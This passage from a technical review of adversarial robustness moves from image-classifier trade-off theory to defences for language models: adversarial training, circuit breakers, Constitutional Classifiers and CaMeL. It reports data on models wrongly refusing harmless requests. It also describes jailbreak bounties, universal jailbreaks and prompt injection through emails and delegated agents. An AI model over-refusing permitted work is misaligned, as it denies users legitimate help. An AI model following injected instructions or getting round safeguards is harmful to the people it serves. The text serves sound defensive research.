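But large distances between sampled inputs do not rule out a forced trade-off. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the 10,000 weak features of the earlier example. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature, and with so many noisy features, at least one difference is almost always large. The smallest distance between two inputs with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4, over sixty times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test,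 yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new inputs from this task can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

A classifier could still be perfect on that sample by memorising it, but for a test set this would mean knowing the labels in advance. The classifier in the separation proof also needs information a developer doesn't have, because it uses the distance from x to every possible member of each class, and a developer has only the training images. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from all training images of other classes, but it may be further still from those of its own class, so the nearest training image can have the wrong label.

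Yang and colleagues also constructed proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that training can find one that also works on new images. Poor performance on new images was the main weakness of adversarial training in their comparison.

### How much more data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from a limited sample. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which each class is a cloud of points with d features. The class means are about 1 and −1 in a typical feature (with signs that vary between features), and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about d^¼. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Robust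 accuracy of 99% takes a number of examples proportional to

ε² · √d

A rough calculation shows why. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With one training example, the weights are that example's features, which are mostly noise. On a clean input, the noise largely cancels over the d features, and the correct class leads by about d. An attacker can shift every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. These shifts add up instead of cancelling, and they reduce the lead by about ε · d · d^¼. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the lead stays positive only if n is larger than about ε²√d.

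Schmidt and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, a task with four times as many features needs roughly twice as many examples. But with enough data, the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears in this task, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

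The extra data requirement depends on the type of data. If every feature is either −1 or 1, one example is again enough for a classifier that first rounds each attacked feature back to −1 or 1. MNIST images are mostly black and white, which may be why adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on them in 2018. The same method reached only 47% on CIFAR-10, even though the network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly.

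Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns robust accuracy, but Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, showed that a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. In their example, most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Small perturbations do not change the correct output, so the ideal function is a staircase that is both accurate and robust. With few examples, ordinary training learns a straight line, which is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training data. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each number in the training data, and its predictions at the missing ones are poor. As the number of examples grew, the difference in error shrank, and adversarial training eventually had the lower error. Training in this example has no false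 minima, so poor optimisation cannot explain the result.

Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both classified every clean training image correctly, but their accuracies on clean test images were 95.2% and 87.3%. The gap narrowed with more training images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small training sets and hurt it on larger ones. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to their different choice of starting weights, which improved their adversarial training.

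In theory, more training data can either improve or worsen the clean performance of adversarially trained models. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) analysed simple classification problems in which the effect depends on the strength of the attack. With a weak attack, more data improves clean performance. With a medium attack, performance improves, gets worse for a while and then improves again. With a strong attack, more data makes it worse almost from the start. The effect on real images therefore has to be tested by experiment.

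The experiments on CIFAR-10 support the data explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels unlabelled inputs and adversarial training then uses them alongside the original labelled data. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, this almost removed the trade-off in the staircase task. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, in linear regression, robust self-training gives a clean error no higher than that of ordinary training and a robust error equal to its own clean error. The proof assumes that the developer knows the overall pattern of correlations among the inputs, and learning that pattern in practice takes a great deal of unlabelled data.

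Robust self-training is nearly the same as training on synthetic images that a classifier has labelled, which raised both clean and robust accuracy. The extra images seem to matter more than the procedure. When Yang and colleagues applied robust self-training to the labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, the best version had 83.87% clean and 41.75% robust accuracy, compared with 83.51% and 43.51% for ordinary adversarial training.

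### When a robust classifier is too hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues doubted that data was the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. That number can still be much larger than ordinary learning needs, so the proof is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. On their task, the general method needs a number of examples proportional to d.

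The difficulty may instead lie in finding a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with two features. One is easy to learn and gives high clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can reverse it. The other is robust but hidden. Apart from the easy feature, both classes look like random noise in almost every direction. They are far apart in a few randomly chosen directions, but even there, many of their averages match those of random noise.

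The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, not from individual examples. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, is usually of this kind. The number of averages such an algorithm must query grows exponentially with the number of features, even though a moderate number of examples contains enough information. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can solve a related task, although a classifier exists that is robust to perturbations about as large as the inputs.

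These results show that robust learning can be intractable, but nobody has shown that the robust features of photographs are this hard to learn. People classify most attacked images correctly, so visual categories evidently have robust features that some learning process can find. The good fit on training images does not show whether learning those features is tractable, because a large network can memorise robust answers for the training set without finding features that work on new images.

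### Whether the definition demands too much

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the trade-off to the way adversarial training defines a robust error. The usual definition compares the network's output at every perturbed image with the label probabilities of the original image, but the true probabilities may change within the perturbation budget. Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 60% probability. A network that outputs both probabilities correctly has no error in the ordinary sense, yet the usual definition penalises it for not outputting 90% for both images.

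Their alternative, SCORE, compares the network's output at each perturbed image with the true probabilities at that same image:

average over x of [ max over x′ of D( true probabilities at x′, network's probabilities at x′ ) ]

The true probabilities now give an error of zero, so the objective no longer conflicts with accuracy. If D is a proper distance, the two kinds of robust error satisfy

| usual error − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

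Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. A network that drives the usual error to zero has a SCORE of exactly C, which means it has become too smooth. C was about 0.12 in a one-dimensional example where Pang and colleagues could compute it, and SCORE started to rise once training pushed the usual error below that value.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, and estimates of how they change were too noisy to use in training. Pang and colleagues therefore minimised the upper bound, which meant replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in existing methods with a squared difference. Their networks, trained with the help of a million synthetic images, ranked among the best on RobustBench in 2022. That result supports the new loss more than the explanation behind it, because RobustBench scores each attacked image against the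 original label, and a drop in that label's probability from 90% to 60% leaves it the most likely class.

The explanation also requires that the correct label of some images become less certain within the budget. If every label were certain and the classes were as well separated as Yang and colleagues suppose, C would be zero and the two definitions would have the same ideal solution.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes changing the definition of accuracy. A classifier can raise its ordinary accuracy by using any correlation in its training data, including shortcuts that fail when conditions change. Measuring accuracy under interventions on those conditions would instead favour features that cause the label. This removes the conflict with robustness by no longer counting accuracy gained from shortcuts, but a user whose images resemble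 the training data would still lose that accuracy. The argument also concerns changes of environment more than small worst-case perturbations, and it gives no method for finding causal features in an image.

### A ceiling that certified networks have passed

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. They derived this limit from the Bayes error, the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because some inputs could belong to more than one class. They argue that requiring robustness spreads each label over the surrounding region, which increases the overlap between classes. In one of their artificial two-dimensional tasks, this blurring raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. To calculate the limit, they excluded inputs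 near the blurred class boundaries and subtracted the uncertainty that remained elsewhere.

The 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10 is for a budget of 2/255, not the usual 8/255. A ceiling cannot rise as the budget grows, so this one also applies at 8/255, where the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. A stronger attack could still reconcile the two figures, but it would have to lower the network's accuracy by more than six points. The conflict is far larger at 2/255, where the 2026 model of Huang and colleagues has 91.74% accuracy under attack. For the ceiling to hold, about a quarter of the test images would need adversarial examples that the attacks had missed.

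Two certified results also exceed the ceiling. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reported 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255 on the full test set, with 86.2% clean accuracy. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* reports 70.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 512 images. That certificate covers every perturbation within 2/255, since the longest has an ℓ2 length of about 0.43. Both results exceed the ceiling by about one and a half times the sampling error, so neither would be decisive alone. Zhang and Sun compared their ceiling with methods that train networks for provable bounds, but not with randomised smoothing. They give 62.84% as the best result from the methods they compared.

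The accuracy of the ceiling also depends on the estimate of how the classes are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds the bumps together. With only 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the width of the bumps probably affects where the classes appear to overlap more than the images do. A separate estimate in the same paper puts the Bayes error on clean CIFAR-10 images at 3% or more, although the best ordinary classifier misclassifies only 0.5% of the test images.

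The formula can fail even when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose one class is spread evenly from −3.2 to −1.2 and the other from 1.2 to 3.2, and an attacker can move an input by up to 1. No attack can move an input across zero, so a classifier that uses only the sign is always right. The formula first blurs the classes by 1, extending them to −0.2 and 0.2, then counts blurred inputs near the boundary as lost. It gives a ceiling of 95.5%, but the correct value is 100%.

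The Bayes error still matters, because if some images are truly ambiguous within the perturbation budget, every classifier must lose some accuracy on them. Zhang and Sun point out that human annotators disagreed about the label of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were shown. But disagreement can also come from careless answers, and an image with one dissenting vote still has a clear majority label. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), considers a weaker requirement, that a prediction hold for most perturbations instead of all of them. That may suit random disturbances, but an attacker will look for the perturbations that change the prediction.

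### Far from other photographs, close to another judgement

A CIFAR-10 image can be much closer to the point where human judgement changes than to the nearest photograph of another class. Images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, or 54 steps on the 0–255 scale, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks of at most eight steps can change what people see in an image.

ℓ∞ distance makes the difference especially large. Two photographs are far apart if even one colour value differs a lot, and photographs of different animals differ in background, position and lighting as well as in the animal. Changing one pixel from black to white gives the largest possible distance, 1, but a horse is still a horse. An attack does the reverse. It changes thousands of values slightly, all in directions that make the horse look more like a dog, and leaves the irrelevant differences alone. Robust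 networks appear to be good guides to those directions. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on a robust network fooled people more easily than those computed on an ordinary one.

These images force a loss of accuracy only if the classifier has to agree with people. A benchmark keeps the original label, so a classifier that answers "horse" for every perturbation within the budget is marked correct, even where people would say "dog". The measured distances allow such a classifier, because no dog photograph in the dataset is close enough to the horse to require a different answer. A classifier that agreed with people everywhere would be marked wrong on those images under attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would score about 90% on the benchmark.

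Training probably pushes networks towards human judgement on such images. A network learns from real photographs which shapes and colours indicate a dog, and the attack adds some of them to the picture of the horse. To still label the image a horse, the network would have to ignore features it needs to recognise dogs in other images.

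## Alternatives to adversarial training in language models

A language model can give many acceptable replies to the same request, whereas an image classifier has one correct label to preserve under attack, so researchers measure language models differently. They replace robust accuracy with attack success, the share of forbidden requests for which an attacker gets a harmful reply. They replace clean accuracy with usefulness, which covers scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and conversation, and the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Several alternatives to adversarial training greatly reduce attack success, some with almost no loss on the ordinary tests. Their drawbacks are mostly false alarms, tasks that the system can no longer do, or extra computation.

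### No fixed budget and no standard attack

Adversarial training of an image classifier aims to keep the label the same for every image within a small distance of the original. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that safety training aims to stop the model from producing harmful text, whatever the prompt. Distance between prompts is little help with this, because two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, while changing one word can turn a question about killing weeds into one about killing a neighbour. Text therefore has no counterpart to the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used for images.

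AutoAttack also depends on a simple test of success, whether the predicted label is wrong. For a language model, a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is harmful and detailed enough to matter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid people to break a guarded model. The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the safeguards. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that the field risks repeating the history of image defences. Stronger adaptive testing has already lowered many published robustness results.

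A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that a developer can make a given model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

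### Adversarial training on prompts and activations

The usual loss for adversarial training of a language model, as *MixAT* (2025) gives it, has three terms:

L = log P(harmful reply | x′) − log P(safe reply | x′) − log P(good reply | ordinary request)

Here x′ is the attacked version of a harmful request, chosen to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. Lowering the first two terms makes the harmful reply less likely and the safe one more likely, while the third term keeps the model useful.

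Searching for x′ among real texts is slow. R2D2 does this and needs more than 100 GPU-hours for a seven-billion-parameter model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it can follow gradients as PGD does on images. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of later layers. Both take less computation than R2D2, but most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text. MixAT combines text and embedding attacks by perturbing the embeddings of real attack prompts.

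The next table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. MMLU tests knowledge, MT-Bench scores conversation, and XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. In the last column, a request counts as successfully attacked if any of the methods tried worked on it.

| Training | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (%) | XSTest, answered (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
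| No defence | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 33.6 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 70.0 |
| LAT, variant that best preserves usefulness | 55.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| MixAT | 55.8 | 54.3 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with a second attack in training | 55.9 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 7.5 |

Knowledge scores alone don't capture most of the loss in usefulness. MixAT lowers MMLU by only 0.4 points, but the model refuses about a quarter of the harmless XSTest requests. On Llama-3-8B, the share of these requests answered falls from 98.0% to 40.0%. In the last two rows, stronger training halves attack success but raises wrongful refusals by almost 18 points. All the attack figures are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of only 40 requests, so small differences mean little.

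Hu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining weakness to training sets that cover too little of natural language. Their remedy is synthetic training data, similar to the synthetic images that improved robust classifiers. A text diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts likely to precede each harmful reply, and training uses the 16 most effective. The method then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts, limiting the number of attack steps but not the size of the perturbation. Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods that use fixed datasets.

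### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train on harmful replies instead of attacks. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, so they try to disrupt the internal activity that produces it. The method compares the activations of the original model, r₀(x), with those of the model in training, r(x), on two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, h, and the other contains ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should not change, u:

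L = a · max(0, cos(r₀(h), r(h))) + b · ‖r₀(u) − r(u)‖

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The left-hand term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and the right-hand term keeps those for ordinary text in place. Training starts with all the weight on a and ends with a and b equal. After training, the model should produce nonsense if an attack gets past its refusals.

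Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with ordinary refusal training and with R2D2 on Mistral-7B models. Attack success here is the average over ten tests, one of which used no attack.

| Measure | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM benchmarks (%) | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

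Circuit breakers gave more protection than adversarial training, with a much smaller loss of usefulness and no extra computation when the model runs. R2D2, the adversarially trained model, did better against the attack used in its training, which succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The comparison is not fully fair, because R2D2 was fine-tuned differently from the other two models. But *MixAT* also reports a large drop in R2D2's MT-Bench score, so the difference in fine-tuning probably does not explain most of its loss of usefulness.

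The evidence on wrongful refusals is less favourable. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the training text meant to keep the model unchanged, so XSTest cannot fairly measure wrongful refusals by their published models. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained circuit breakers without XSTest. The share of harmless requests answered fell slightly for Llama and drastically for Mistral, which had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

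*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 16.5% of requests when trained with circuit breakers and 28.5% when trained with LAT, a form of adversarial training. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were almost equal, at 17.0% with circuit breakers and 17.5% with CAT, another form of adversarial training. Circuit breakers therefore sometimes cause fewer wrongful refusals than adversarial training, but they do not eliminate them.

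Zou and colleagues also report that circuit breakers protect against PGD attacks on models that accept images, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary tests. Preventing harmful text is easier than robust image classification, because the defence succeeds even if the model outputs gibberish, while an image classifier still has to give the right label.

### Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs

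A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and block harmful exchanges with another model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers work this way:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, such as school chemistry and the purification of restricted chemicals.
2. A language model generates examples of both kinds, along with translations, paraphrases and attempts to evade the safeguards.
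3. An input classifier learns to flag harmful requests, and an output classifier learns to flag harmful replies.
4. In use, the output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

For a reply of T tokens with label y (harmful or not), the output classifier's training loss is

L = λ · L(next token) + sum over t from 1 to T of L(y, p(harmful | first t tokens))

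The left-hand term preserves the classifier's general language ability. The sum trains it to predict from each partial reply whether the whole reply will be harmful. Because the training data include simulated attacks, the method moves part of adversarial training into the classifiers rather than eliminating it.

The threshold directly controls the trade-off. The first version blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a domain. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions. Sharma and colleagues then built a less restrictive version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and it blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The two protection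 results come from different tests, so they do not show that the second version was as secure as the first. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak in the earlier generation.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), saves most of this computation by checking traffic in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. In the paper's example, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and reply together, and the system combines the two scores.

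A harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, so during training, penalising every low score early in the exchange would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by the exponential of its average score, which makes high scores count much more than low scores on a harmless opening.

The next table compares their systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

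| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The newest generation adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with about 23.7% for the previous one. Its improvement in protection is less certain than this saving. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third system, although this took substantial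 effort and automated tools.

For most users, these classifiers nearly avoid the trade-off. The newest system refuses one request in 2,000, presumably including some harmful ones, and leaves every other reply unchanged. The rate is this low because the classifiers target only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and few people ask about anything close to those subjects. People who do get most of the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. A classifier covering many kinds of harm would have more borderline cases. Neither team's main comparisons include adversarial training, so their results do not show which method protects better at the same refusal rate.

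### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Language models that act as agents read emails and web pages and use tools such as calendars or payment systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that material and the agent follows them. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits the damage without trying to make the model recognise such instructions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the data flow:

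1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against security policies and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

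Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. The program is fixed before any model reads the email, so text in the email cannot add another action. The email could still supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything there.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. The tests used no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the program in advance. Each cell gives the figure without CaMeL and then with it. MultiAgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks, and AssetOpsBench industrial maintenance tasks.

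| Model | Attack success (%) | MultiAgentDojo, harmless tasks completed (%) | AssetOpsBench, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 | 88.4 / 67.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 | 87.5 / 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 | 78.4 / 38.1 | 81.2 / 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 | 76.3 / 42.3 | 75.9 / 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 | 64.3 / 20.5 |

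The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Sending this text through a separate channel reduced attack success to zero for every model, but GPT-5.5 then completed only 66.0% of the MultiAgentDojo tasks.

CaMeL loses functionality mainly because the privileged model has to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs another and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case. Stronger models tend to plan better and lose less, but they also resist more of these attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark unaided, so adding CaMeL made it less useful with no measured gain in protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed, and CaMeL's guarantee matters most against attacks that benchmarks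 don't include.

Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote programs averaging 213 lines, and about half of those lines covered situations that did not arise. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the program, but false information on the screen could still influence which planned actions the agent took.

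CaMeL also uses more tokens and time. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, and 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts. *ToolFence* (2026) measured 81.7 seconds per task for CaMeL, compared with 6.31. Lighter designs reduce this overhead. CapLite's own system used 17,100 tokens per task, was about as useful as CaMeL, and had no successful attacks. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent with two simple defences completed 77.5% of harmless tasks with 0.4% attack success, while CaMeL completed 30.0%. Combining four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5.0% of harmless tasks.

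The protection also depends on how developers build the system. *INFUSE* (2026) added CaMeL-style controls to agents that work through a command line and found no measurable reduction in attack success, though it limits this finding to its own adaptation. The only added defence that helped measurably was one trained into the model. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found a hidden drawback to such training when it tested SecAlign, which trains a model to resist instructions found in data. On Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign reduced the share of successful injections from 49.1% to 0.7%, but the share of cases in which the model ignored suspicious text it should have processed as data rose from 7.7% to 26.1%.

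Security policies would add a burden that Peters-Gill and colleagues did not measure. Willison notes that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may start to approve everything. Stricter policies could then reduce both usefulness and protection.
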